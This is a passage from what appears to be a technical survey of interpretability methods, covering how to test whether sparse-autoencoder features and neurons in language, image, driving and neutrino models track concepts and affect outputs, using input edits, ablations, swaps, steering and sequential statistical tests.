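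Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour phrases. Suppose the activations on reasoning text consist of a fixed cue of length a, plus a varying part of typical length b that is spread evenly over m other directions. An idealised SAE picks the feature activations that minimise the squared error plus λ times the total activation. This shrinks each component by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps a − λ/2. But a typical component of the varying part has size b/√m, so when m is large, nearly all of them vanish. The share of the varying part's squared length that survives is on average at most

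√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b).

With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue keeps 90 percent of its length. The upper limit for the varying part is 48 percent when m is 100 and 0.3 percent when m is 900. If reasoning takes many forms and "wait" takes one, the sparsity penalty is small for a "wait" feature but not for a reasoning feature. The calculation assumes that the SAE already has the right directions, so it makes the experimental result more plausible but proves nothing about trained SAEs.

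In a small extra experiment, amplifying three of the features never improved accuracy on two difficult question sets, and on one it lowered accuracy from 38 percent to between 14 and 33 percent. Ma and colleagues added twice each feature's maximum activation, which could disrupt a model whatever the feature represents. They limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of comparison. Reasoning could still be spread over many features, or a feature could respond to a mixture of reasoning and phrasing.

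### Removing a shortcut and keeping the answer

Ma and colleagues mostly added misleading phrases. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) removes them and keeps the correct answer, which is the D_keep side of the test. It measures a classifier's output instead of a unit's activation, but the edits and statistics would be the same for a unit.

The main example is a task with pairs of sentences, where the first may imply the second, contradict it, or do neither. Words such as "never" in the second sentence often accompany contradiction, so a classifier can learn to count negations. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns of this kind, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any input. Statistical filters reduced them to ten.

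For each pattern, GPT-4o rewrote examples so that the pattern disappeared and the relation between the sentences stayed the same. The program code confirmed the removal, and a model from another developer, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the answer had survived. The effect is the average of

Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair),

where the label is the one that the pattern usually accompanies. A pattern counted as a shortcut if removing it lowered this probability by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p < 0.01 in a paired test.

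The classifier BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and the related RoBERTa relied on six. Removing words shared by the two sentences lowered BERT's probability of "implies" by as much as 15 points, and removing negations lowered its probability of "contradicts" by about 8 points. The three patterns that only BERT used have the same statistical association with the labels for both models, so analyzing the text collection alone could not have revealed this difference.

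The pattern with the strongest association, "always" or "every" followed by "never" or "no", was the only one that neither model appeared to use. This case is weak support for Ravuru and Srivastava's conclusion that strong associations needn't matter to a model, though the conclusion is true in general. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, a larger drop than for two patterns that passed. The pattern failed because only 27 usable pairs remained, too few to reliably detect an effect of that size.

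Film reviews gave a different result. The suspected shortcuts were lists of words like "terrible" and "superb", and removing those words while keeping the review's opinion changed the classifier's output by less than 1 point. None of the 13 tested lists counted as a shortcut. The classifier's answer stayed the same when other words expressed the same opinion, so it was invariant to the change in wording.

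The conclusions depend on the edits preserving the correct label. A human reviewer audited 100 accepted edits, half from the sentence pairs and half from a collection of online comments. The edits had removed the pattern in 98 cases and kept the correct label in 94. Of the 50 sentence-pair edits, 45 kept the correct label, and the five failures were subtle, such as "never" becoming "rarely".

An error rate of 10 percent can matter when the effects are small. If each faulty edit lowered the probability by 50 points, those edits alone would lower the average by 5 points, enough to exceed the 3-point threshold. The real distortion is probably smaller, because the reviewer counted borderline cases as failures. Still, anyone using such edits to judge a unit should audit a sample, drop the faulty pairs and check that the effect remains.

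### Editing driving scenes

Researchers can now use image editors to run the same kind of test on realistic pictures. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) applied it to a model that plans a car's path from a front camera, the car's recent motion and the intended route. They trained an SAE with 384 features on the model's final internal summary of the scene, and edited the pictures in four steps.

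1. An object detector lists what is in the picture.
2. A vision-language model proposes at most one edit that suits the scene, for example adding a pedestrian only where there is a crosswalk.
3. A program rejects any proposal outside a fixed list of ten edits to traffic lights, pedestrians and stop signs.
4. A diffusion model, which generates images from text instructions, carries out the edit.

They then ran the planner on the original and edited pictures with the same motion and route, and recorded each feature's change divided by that feature's usual standard deviation. The procedure produced 615 edited pictures from 1,000 scenes. The edits included 193 lights changed from green to red, 95 changed from red to green, 145 added pedestrians and 46 added stop signs.

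Keeping the other inputs fixed was essential here. In a separate analysis of 9,000 pictures, each combined with three routes and two histories of motion, about two thirds of the variation in the features came from route and motion alone. A car approaching a red light has usually begun to slow down, so simply comparing red-light and green-light scenes could easily turn up a speed feature, whereas paired edits keep the speed the same.

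In one example, editing a green light to red strongly changed a few features, and the planned path went from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign changed other features and shortened the path. This is good evidence that the features respond to what is in the camera image. Amplifying the same features separately tests whether they make the planner brake, and those results agreed only modestly with the results of the edits.

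The experiment has no control edits, so it can't show how much of each change comes from the light or sign and how much from the editor. While adding one stop sign, the editor also warped the scene and deleted parked cars. Gagvani and colleagues show this and other failures but don't report how often they occur. One useful control would be to repaint a parked car in the same scenes, which should hardly affect a traffic-light feature. The researchers could also compare the two directions of the traffic-light edit, since a feature that rises when lights turn red should fall when they turn green. A feature that rises in both cases is probably responding to traces of the editing.

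### Generating new images from a description

An easier method is to generate new pictures from a written description instead of starting from an original picture. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this method to check descriptions of neurons in image classifiers. They take the 20 pictures that activate a neuron most strongly, group them by similarity, and use CLIP to choose descriptions for each group from a fixed vocabulary. They then generate pictures from each description. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99 percent of ordinary pictures do. One neuron had a rate of 0.98 for "curly dense coat" but 0.26 for "small round beards", although both descriptions came from the pictures that activated it most strongly.

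Ji and colleagues' descriptions reached an average rate of 86 percent on one standard classifier, compared with 58 percent for an earlier labelling method. But their verification step discards every description with a below-average rate, and they then recompute the average. If four descriptions had rates of 90, 80, 40 and 30 percent, this would raise the average from 60 to 85 percent without improving any of them. Without the verification step, their average was 73 percent, which is a fairer comparison. Even this comparison favours their method, because it also drops neurons without clear preferences before it starts.

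This test still depends on a label, because it uses the description. A low rate could mean that the neuron doesn't track the concept, that the vocabulary lacks the right word, or that the generator draws the concept badly. The average rate was 75 percent for satellite pictures, which look very different from most of the generator's training data, and 84 percent for ordinary scenes.

Generation also fails to separate a concept from the things that usually appear with it. A generator prompted for a dog may well draw one on grass, because so many photographs show dogs on grass, and a grass unit would then be mistaken for a dog unit. Editing also requires naming the concept, because someone has to specify what to remove. But each edited picture can be compared with its original, and erasing the dog leaves the grass in place.

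Another method finds pairs that already exist. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, match each of a unit's strongest pictures with the most similar picture on which its activation is below average. If the strongest pictures show cats in cartons and their matches show cats elsewhere, the unit probably responds to cartons. To choose a label, they represent both pictures as embeddings of length 1 and subtract what the two share:

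v = p − γ(p · q)q,

where p is the embedding of the activating picture, q that of its match, and γ a number between 0 and 1. They average v over the pairs, giving more weight to strong activations, and choose the label whose embedding fits best.

They tested the labels on generated images, measuring the average activation as a share of the unit's maximum on real pictures. For one classifier, the score was 34 percent, compared with 28 percent for the method they extended, which uses only activating pictures. For one kind of SAE, the scores were 57 and 50 percent. The contrast also changed one feature's label from "spider" to "spider web", and images of webs activated the feature more strongly.

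Subtraction can remove too much. One feature responded to elephants, and its matched pictures showed other animals in similar places. Subtracting everything the elephant pictures shared with them also removed "animal", and the chosen label became "elephant tree", a plant. Setting γ to 0.5 restored "African elephant". The problem was worse with photographs of skin lesions, where the activating and matched pictures had an average similarity of 0.96. There was also no suitable image generator for skin lesions, so Bouanani and colleagues had to use a label-based correlation instead.

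### Edits that change too much

The warped street and the change from "never" to "rarely" are both unintended changes, and checking that the concept is gone is not enough to catch them. A separate check has to confirm that the rest of the input is unchanged, preferably with a different tool from the one that made the edit. Control edits then measure any remaining damage.

When an online comment contained more than one suspected shortcut, Ravuru and Srivastava usually removed them all at once. Removing interjections along with other suspected shortcuts lowered BERT's probability that a comment was toxic by 24 points, but removing interjections alone had no significant effect. The joint figure is therefore only an upper limit on each shortcut's effect, and researchers need to remove a shortcut on its own before attributing the change to it.

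Sarcasm, reasoning or a formal style may run through a whole text, so removing one of them means rewriting the text rather than editing one part. The control then has to be just as extensive. If making a sarcastic review sincere changes 30 percent of its words, the control should also change about 30 percent but keep the sarcasm. Using several independent sincere rewrites also helps, because they all remove the sarcasm but will have different side effects. If no convincing rewrite exists, naturally occurring pairs like those of Bouanani and colleagues may be the best substitute.

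An edit can also change the response just because the result looks unnatural. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) tested for this directly in *What is Missing?*. For each unit in the last layer of three image classifiers, they took the 100 most activating pictures and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. Some patches were random pieces of other pictures, and others were the pieces that activated the unit least.

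| Classifier | Average activation, no patch | With a random patch | With a least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

The random patches have equally abrupt edges, so they show what pasting alone does. In VGG19, pasting accounts for 0.30 of the total drop of 2.04. In ViT-B/16, it accounts for 0.04 of 0.10, so ignoring the control would overstate the effect of the patch's content by two thirds.

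### Units that respond to an absence

Hesse and colleagues designed this experiment to show that some units respond when something is missing. They say a unit encodes the absence of a concept in a picture if adding the concept lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit receives positive input from one concept and has a negative weight on another. For example, a unit that helps to recognise Border Collies may be active when a picture contains features of a Border Collie and no features of a Leonberger, another breed of dog. In the examples they inspected, the suppressing concept often came from a closely related category.

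Swapping one feature for another can mislead a researcher when the new feature suppresses the unit. Suppose unit A responds to an Irish setter's snout, while unit B responds to reddish fur unless a spaniel's snout is present. Replacing the setter's snout with a spaniel's lowers both activations, so the swap cannot distinguish the units. A researcher can distinguish them by removing one snout and adding the other in separate edits. Covering the setter's snout with plain fur lowers only A, and adding a spaniel's snout elsewhere in the picture lowers only B.

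To find what to add, a researcher can look for the inputs that activate the unit least. The search has to use the unit's value before any step that turns negative numbers into zero, because after that step a suppressed unit looks the same as an idle one. Hesse and colleagues also calculate how much each part of a picture contributes to the unit's value. They use pictures from other categories for this, because a suppressing concept is usually missing from the pictures that activate the unit.

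Hesse and colleagues' experiment with skin lesions shows that checking only for a concept's presence can miss a classifier's reliance on its absence. They trained a classifier on photographs in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. They then used a standard method to stop the classifier from treating the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. The corrected classifier recognised 88 percent of malignant lesions in photographs without patches, but only 17 percent when patches were added, because it still treated the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. Training it not to rely on either the presence or the absence of a patch raised the second figure to 43 percent.

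## Removing or altering the unit to see what depends on it

A unit can respond only to a particular concept without affecting the model's output. Editing the input can't show whether the unit affects the output, because the edit also changes everything else the model computes from the input. To test this, a researcher keeps the input fixed, changes the unit during the run, and compares the output with that of an ordinary run.

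### Ablating, swapping and steering

An SAE feature i has an activation f_i(x) and a direction d_i. Giving the feature a new value v turns the model's activations x into

x′ = x + (v − f_i(x)) · d_i.

The rest of x stays the same, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The formula also works for a neuron, with d_i as that neuron's position in the list. The common interventions differ only in v.

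| Intervention | New value v | What a changed output suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The output needs the unit |
| Mean ablation | The unit's average over many inputs | The output needs the unit to depart from its usual level |
| Resampling ablation | The unit's value on a random other input | The output needs the value that belongs to this input |
| Swap | The unit's value on an input chosen to differ in the concept | The unit can carry the concept from one input to another |
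| Steering | f_i(x) plus a chosen amount | The unit can drive the output |

Zero is a normal value for most SAE features, which are inactive on most inputs, but not for a neuron whose activation always lies between 4 and 6, where the mean would be safer. For a neuron that is always near −3 or +3, the mean can be 0, a value the neuron never takes. Resampling always inserts a value that does occur, but the result depends on which input supplied it, so the test needs more runs. The choice of replacement value can change the conclusion. The forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports such a case for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

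Researchers also differ in how much they remove. Some erase everything that x contains along d_i, including contributions from other features that point partly the same way. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) began with this method and then switched to subtracting only the feature's own contribution, as the formula above does. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) examine partial suppression, which removes even less, as an alternative to full removal.

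A swap allows a more specific prediction than an ablation. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses swaps to find out which features of GPT-2 small encode which country a city is in. If a set of features encodes that Toronto is in Canada, giving them the values they have for Tokyo should make the model place Toronto in Japan. With an ablation, we could predict only that the model would become less sure of Canada.

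Ablation and steering can give different results for the same unit, and both results can be correct. Suppose a model answers "dog" whenever at least one of two units is active. When both are active, zeroing one doesn't change the answer, but when both are inactive, steering either one up from zero produces it. If the model instead requires both units, zeroing either one removes the answer, but steering only one up from zero doesn't produce it.

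Neither test identifies what the unit means. Zeroing a unit that helps keep all activations at a normal size would damage the answer "dog" along with every other answer. Conversely, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that features with clear descriptions can have weak effects, and that steering can even push the output the wrong way.

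### A full protocol, from association to removal

The neutrino detector IceCube records flashes of light in Antarctic ice. PolarBERT, a model trained on these recordings, summarises each event in 256 numbers. A small network called the direction head uses these numbers to compute where the neutrino came from. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 1,024 features on the summaries, then tested which features track physical concepts and which ones the model uses. They divided a million simulated events into five separate sets, so that no event was used both to find a feature and to test it, and set the rules for each stage before evaluating it.

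The first stage, association, is an ordinary label-based score. Some light pulses carry a flag for incomplete recording, which often means noise. A program labels an event "clean" if flagged pulses make up less than 5 percent of its pulses and less than 5 percent of their total charge. The contrasting events consist almost entirely of flagged pulses. A main candidate had to separate the two kinds with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.75.

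The next stage, selectivity, tests whether a property other than cleanliness explains the separation. Clean events also tend to be brighter, so a brightness feature could be mistaken for a cleanliness feature. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore compared clean and noisy events matched on the number of pulses, the total charge, the number of unflagged pulses and the neutrino's direction. The best feature scored 0.91 before matching and 0.79 under the strictest matching. It also separated bright clean events from dim clean ones, scoring 0.82, so they named it "bright-clean" rather than "clean".

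The noisy-event feature could not be tested on events matched for their number of unflagged pulses, because that number almost determines whether an event is noisy. The feature passed every control that was possible, but the data can't separate noisiness from the number of unflagged pulses.

The last stage is intervention. To count as needed by the direction head, a feature had to meet three conditions when removed. The average error on events with the concept had to rise by at least 0.05 degrees. That rise had to score at least 2 on

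z = (effect − mean effect of controls) / standard deviation of control effects,

where the controls were 20 other features, active about as often. Finally, the difference between the effects on events with and without the concept had to score at least 2 as well.

| Stage | Features remaining |
|---|---|
| All features in the SAE | 1,024 |
| Leading candidates for clean or noisy events | 13 |
| Passed the association and selectivity rules | 2, plus 1 kept as "secondary" |
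| Confirmed on new events | 3 |
| Needed by the direction head | 0 |
| Needed by a second head that predicts the error | 2 |

The secondary feature missed the 0.75 threshold but passed the matching check, so keeping it was a less clear-cut decision than the others. It scored 0.84 on new events under the strictest matching, which supports keeping it.

Removing the bright-clean feature raised the direction error by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 for the controls. For scale, replacing the whole summary with its average changed the predicted direction by 56 degrees. Removing one feature might have little effect because many others carry the same information, so the team also removed all 194 features whose activation falls steadily as events get noisier. The error fell by 0.02 degrees. They then gave noisy events the feature values of clean ones, and the reverse, and swapped values between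 bright and dim events. None of these ten experiments had a larger effect than making the same changes to control features.

Such a complete absence of effects might mean that the SAE had isolated nothing a network could use. To check, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a second head on the same 256 numbers to predict how wrong the direction would be. Removing the bright-clean feature now raised the predicted value of log(1 + error in degrees) by 0.31, which multiplies 1 + error by about 1.36. The result held in all four SAEs they trained from different random starts. Removing the noisy-event feature lowered the prediction, as expected, but the effect exceeded the minimum size in only one of the three SAEs that had such a feature. For this head, they removed the secondary feature only together with the main one.

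The same feature is unused for one output and important for another, so a claim that a model uses a unit is incomplete unless it names the output. Removing and rescaling features showed that the second head depends on the bright-clean feature. These experiments are weaker evidence that adding the feature to a noisy event would make the head treat that event as clean.

### Testing many features and stopping early

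Testing thousands of features in this way requires a correction for those that pass by chance, and *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that intervening on features does not provide that correction. Researchers also tend to check results as they arrive and stop when the results seem good enough. With an ordinary 5 percent test, checking five times at equal intervals raises the chance of a false positive to about 14 percent.

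*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) addresses both problems with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. The method updates each candidate's e-value with each paired ablation, and the researcher may stop at any time.

Betting is one standard way to build such a value, and Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies it to interventions on models. Suppose that on each prompt a researcher ablates the candidate in one run and a matched control in another. Let B be 1 if ablating the candidate does more damage and 0 otherwise. If the candidate is no more important than the control, B is 1 at most half the time. Start with a capital of 1 and multiply it after each prompt by

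1 + λ(B − ½),

where λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 1, a win multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. When wins and losses are equally likely these average to 1, so nobody can expect to profit from a useless feature. The chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the researcher looks.

After nine wins and one loss, the capital is 1.5⁹ × 0.5 ≈ 19.2, just short of 20. One more win raises it to 28.8, so the researcher can stop after 11 prompts. Asiaee adjusts the bet as results arrive and reports needing 10 to 30 times fewer runs than a simpler method with the same guarantee.

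For many features at once, Khera uses a procedure called e-BH, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted features. Sort the K e-values from largest to smallest, find the largest k for which the k-th value is at least

K / (αk),

and accept the first k features. With ten features and α = 0.05, the thresholds for k = 1 to 4 are 200, 100, 67 and 50. If the four highest e-values are 450, 120, 90 and 30, the procedure accepts three features. The earlier feature, with its 28.8, would not pass here. With 10,000 features, a single discovery would require an e-value of 200,000, but 31 wins in a row are enough to reach that.

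e-BH stays valid however the features depend on one another, which matters because the ablations share prompts and SAE features often occur together. The scale is realistic, too. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) analyses 3.9 million features in six models, using zero ablation and a related correction.

Khera tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small on a task where the model has to name the recipient of a gift. The procedure accepted six, and five of them have published descriptions that fit the task. On artificial data with known answers, it made no false discoveries in ten repetitions. An older method, knockoffs, which compares each feature with a synthetic imitation, accepted none of the 89. This comparison is limited because, at the 5 percent level, the standard form of knockoffs accepts either no features or at least 20, so it had to accept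 none if only six mattered.

The model may still use the other 83 features. Khera's test counts a feature only if it is necessary, so it will miss one whose information the model also holds elsewhere.

Asiaee adds that a result applies only to the stated mix of inputs and interventions. Swapping a random tenth of a model's internal variables is a much milder test than swapping half, and an explanation can pass one test and fail the other.

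### Effects on reworded prompts

An ablation effect also needs testing under concept-preserving changes, since the model may use a unit only in one kind of sentence. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, makes this one of five stages:

1. State in advance what would count as success.
2. Extract candidate features.
3. Intervene on them.
4. Repeat the tests under changed conditions.
5. Measure how the features perform in a practical use, such as monitoring.

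The demonstration uses GPT-2 small and the same task as Khera. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the correct next word is "Mary". The measure is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averages 3.7, or odds of about 40 to 1 in favor of the right name. For each of 16 names, an SAE trained on 2,000 such prompts had at least one feature that was strongly active when that person was the recipient and only weakly active when they were the giver.

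Munigety found that zeroing such a feature lowered the difference by an average of 0.67 when its name was the answer, and hardly at all otherwise. Removing 15 of the features together still left 98 percent of the answers correct. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary for it.

Removing 15 features is a weaker test than it sounds. If each feature serves one name, a prompt whose answer is Mary loses only the feature for Mary, and the other 14 removals don't affect it. With a lead of 3.7, the removals could also do a lot of damage without changing the answer. Removing many features that all serve the same answer would better test whether the model can do without them.

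For the fourth stage, Munigety changed the places and objects in the prompts, and separately changed the sentence to the form "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a book to". The table also includes one attention head, head 9 in layer 9. Its recovery is measured by swapping the names in a prompt and then copying in the head's output from the original run. A recovery of 0 means the copied output has no effect, and 1 means it fully restores the original preference.

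| Prompts | Average drop when a feature is zeroed | Recovery from the attention head |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| New places and objects | 0.79 | 1.07 |
| New sentence form | 0.42 | 0.96 |

All ten features tested stayed strongly active in the new sentence form, with average activations of 27 to 44, compared with 28 to 52 before, but zeroing them had only half the effect. The features therefore pass a test of invariance, but the evidence that the model uses them is much weaker in the new form than in the original.

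The size of the fall is uncertain because Munigety gives the original drop as 0.67 in one experiment and 0.89 in another, so the fall to 0.42 is either 37 or 53 percent. Measurements of single features vary even more. For the name Sid, the drop on ordinary prompts was 0.34 in one measurement and 0.85 in another, a large difference compared with the changes under study. The SAE was also trained only on the original sentence form, so it may describe activations on the new form less well.

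The same noise affects another of Munigety's findings, that the features most selective for one name had the smallest effects. The correlation across the ten features is −0.56, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.88 to 0.11. This result is a good reason not to rank features by selectivity alone, but it is not evidence that more selective features matter less.

Tests with new names showed that some units were narrow. For eight names absent from the SAE's training prompts, none of the ten features was the most active. Three other features were, each for two to four names. A researcher who had studied only the original names would have missed these three features.

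### Editing features in image models

In image models, a researcher can often judge by eye whether the output changed in the right way. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) edited SAE features in two vision transformers. They encoded each patch's activations, changed one feature and rebuilt the activations. They then added back the part of the original activations that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and passed the result to a simple classifier.

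Lowering a "blue feathers" feature on a photograph of a blue jay changed the predicted species to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. When a "sand" feature was suppressed in every patch of a beach scene, the classifier relabelled the sand as "earth, ground" or "water" and hardly changed its labels for the rest of the picture.

These examples are persuasive because general damage would be unlikely to change the output from a blue jay to its plainer lookalike. But the examples were selected, and they include no control features or count of how often such edits succeed. The team's published code, described in *Module contrib.semseg*, outlines a stronger test. It finds features for every class in a labelled collection, suppresses them, and compares each class's accuracy before and after. If the "sand" feature is specific, suppressing it should lower accuracy for sand and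 leave accuracy for grass and sky unchanged.

Even a clean result would not show which concept the feature tracks. The blue jay's label might change because the feature tracks blue, blue feathers, or the barred pattern on the jay's wing. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) make this objection to relying on changed predictions. They propose raising or lowering a feature in the patches that account for at least 80 percent of its activation, then using a separate network to reconstruct the image from the edited activations. If lowering the feature makes the bars on the wing fade while the blue stays, the feature tracks the bars.

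To test whether these pictures help, they gave the language model GPT-5.6-Terra various kinds of evidence about a feature and asked it which of two new photographs activates the feature more. The figures are the percentages of correct choices for DINOv3 features, and guessing would score 50%.

| Evidence about the feature | Bird photographs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 66.3 | 74.7 |
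| Strongest examples and edited pictures | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Strongest and weakest examples | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| All of these | 74.8 | 76.2 |

The edited pictures helped a little with birds, where species differ in fine details, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet. Adding ordinary pictures that barely activate the feature helped more in both cases. A network trained on real images may also fill in details that usually accompany the edited one, so the reconstruction doesn't reliably isolate the feature.

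### When other components compensate

An ablation can have a small effect because other parts of the model make up for the loss. In the best-known case, from 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied the task of naming the recipient and identified the attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. When they ablated all these heads together, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5 percent, because other heads that normally contribute little took over.

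A researcher can measure this compensation by running the ablation twice. The first run lets later components react, which gives the total effect. The second holds them at their values from a run without the ablation, which gives the direct effect. If a unit's direct effect on the right answer is 3 and its total effect is 0.5, later components have made up 2.5. The unit normally contributes heavily to the right answer, but the model loses little when it is removed.

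Munigety's results may include some compensation, but they can't establish it. He describes head 7 in layer 10 as a backup head because its recovery is −0.54. A negative recovery means copying the head's output favours the wrong name. Wang and colleagues had already classified this head as one that works against the right name, and they identified the backup heads separately, by ablating the main ones.

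The neutrino study limits the problem by changing the final summary, which is the only input to both heads, so information can't reach the output by another route. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found a feature in layer 2 that separates deep from shallow events almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. Removing it changed the direction error by only 0.006 degrees, but this null result is weaker because later layers can still compute depth from the individual pulses.

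Removing a unit can have a small effect because other units compensate or because the ability is spread across many units. The post on zero and mean ablation measured how well a model copies a repeated sequence of tokens. Ablating the 5 SAE features most associated with copying lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, and ablating the top 50 lowered it by 10.1, compared with less than 1 point for 50 random features. No small group of features carries the ability, so testing them one at a time would understate their combined effect.

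### Activations outside their normal range

A large effect can also mislead, because an intervention may produce activations that never occur on real inputs and change the output by making the model malfunction. The feature with the largest effect on the neutrino direction head had failed the selectivity tests. Its average activation rises with an event's brightness, but it separates individual bright and dim events hardly better than chance (0.53). Setting it to zero raised the error by 15 degrees on bright events and 11 degrees on dim ones. A researcher who started with the interventions might have concluded that the model uses brightness to find the direction.

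Rescaling the feature in steps, however, produced a V-shaped error curve, lowest at the feature's natural value and rising whether the feature was scaled up or down. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that the feature supports a well-formed summary and is not a brightness signal.

The V shape alone doesn't prove this. Error measures the distance from the right answer, so pushing a true direction signal either way would also increase the error. Plotting the predicted direction would help, because a direction signal should turn the prediction one way when it rises and the other way when it falls, whereas general damage should scatter the predictions. The same feature had a steady effect in one direction on the second head, whose output simply goes up or down.

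Steering carries the same risk, especially at two or three times a feature's maximum activation, as in some experiments on reasoning and on errors in code. Taking smaller steps within the feature's natural range is safer, as is comparing the result with the effect of adding a random vector of the same length.

### Waking a dormant direction

A swap can produce the predicted output even when the model does not use what the researcher swapped. In 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed how this can happen when the unit is a direction that mixes several neurons.

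A model could contain two internal quantities, c and q. The first, c, is 4 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second, q, is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on all ordinary inputs but would strongly affect the output if it changed. Suppose the supposed unit is the direction halfway between them, v = (1, 1)/√2. On an ordinary input with the concept, (c, q) = (4, 0), so the unit's value is 4/√2 ≈ 2.8. On one without it, c, q and the unit's value are all 0.

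Swapping 2.8 into the input without the concept adds 2.8 × v, which is (2, 2). The change in c has no effect, but q becomes 2, a value it never takes on its own, and the output changes as if the concept were present. The unit tracks the concept through c and drives the output through q, but the model never uses c to produce q. Zeroing the unit on the input with the concept is equally misleading because it moves q to −2.

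The remedy is to split the direction into a part that has no effect on later layers and a part that does, then repeat the swap with the second part alone. In the example, the second part is q, which is 0 on both inputs, so swapping it has no effect. If the model used the unit, the effect would remain. Makelov and colleagues found a misleading direction of this kind in GPT-2 small, again on the task of naming the recipient.

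Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can include explanations that most researchers would accept. The risk of an illusion is greatest when someone searches for the direction that makes a swap work best, since the search favors any dormant component that helps. SAE features are less likely to have this problem because SAE training doesn't optimize for effects on the output, but a feature's direction could still include a dormant part.

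### Shortcuts the model really uses

A unit that tracks a spurious cue can pass every test in this section. If a classifier treats grass as evidence of a dog, zeroing its grass unit lowers the score for "dog", and steering the unit raises it. Matched control features have no such effect, and the result holds up under repeated testing. These results correctly show that the model uses the unit to recognise dogs, even though the unit tracks grass.

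*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) illustrates that writing the word "tiger" on a photograph can make CLIP classify the image as a tiger. A feature for the written word could therefore cause CLIP to answer "tiger" without tracking the animal. Knowing which features are involved in this shortcut is still useful, and the paper uses sparse autoencoder features to defend CLIP against this kind of attack.

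Ablating units on the edited photographs of a dog on a carpet would distinguish a dog unit from the grass unit. Zeroing a dog unit should lower the score for "dog", while zeroing the grass unit should have no effect.

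## Which test catches which fault

Label-based scores and label-free tests are easiest to compare on units whose faults we already know. We rarely know the faults of real units, so this comparison starts with a constructed example and then turns to studies of real models.

### Four units with one label

The constructed example uses 100 pictures, of which 40 show a dog on grass, 10 show a dog indoors, 5 show grass without a dog, and 45 show neither a dog nor grass. Ten of those 45 show wheels. Four units in an image model are all labeled "dog", and each is either fully active or silent on any picture.

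- The dog unit fires on all 50 dogs.
- The grass unit fires on the 45 pictures with grass.
- The dog-and-wheel unit fires on the 50 dogs and the 10 wheels.
- The standing-dog unit fires on 35 dogs and misses the 15 that are lying down.

The label-based score is F1, which measures how far two sets coincide:

F1 = 2 × (dog pictures that activate the unit) / (dog pictures + pictures that activate the unit).

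The score is 1 if the unit fires on every dog and nothing else, and 0 if it fires on no dogs. The grass unit's score is 2 × 40 / (50 + 45) = 0.84. All three faulty units score fairly high, and the grass unit scores slightly higher than the standing-dog unit, even though only the standing-dog unit responds to the dogs themselves.

The table adds the label-free tests. We assume that the model uses all four units when it answers "dog", and that two pictures have a similarity of 0.8 if they are of the same kind and 0.2 otherwise.

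| Test | Dog unit | Grass unit | Dog-and-wheel unit | Standing-dog unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for "dog" | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Still active after the dog changes pose | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Coherence score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Dog erased, lawn kept | Goes silent | Stays active | Goes silent | Goes silent |
| Lawn replaced, dog kept | Stays active | Goes silent | Stays active | Stays active |
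| Activating pictures that still activate the unit once any dog is gone | 0 of 50 | 45 of 45 | 10 of 60 | 0 of 35 |
| Ablation lowers the model's "dog" score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Changing the dog's pose reveals that the unit responds only to standing dogs. If the new poses occur as often as they do in the collection, 30 percent of the dogs are lying down and the unit misses them. Rotating the picture by 15 degrees would not reveal this fault, because a tilted standing dog is still standing, so the test works only if the researcher thinks to vary pose.

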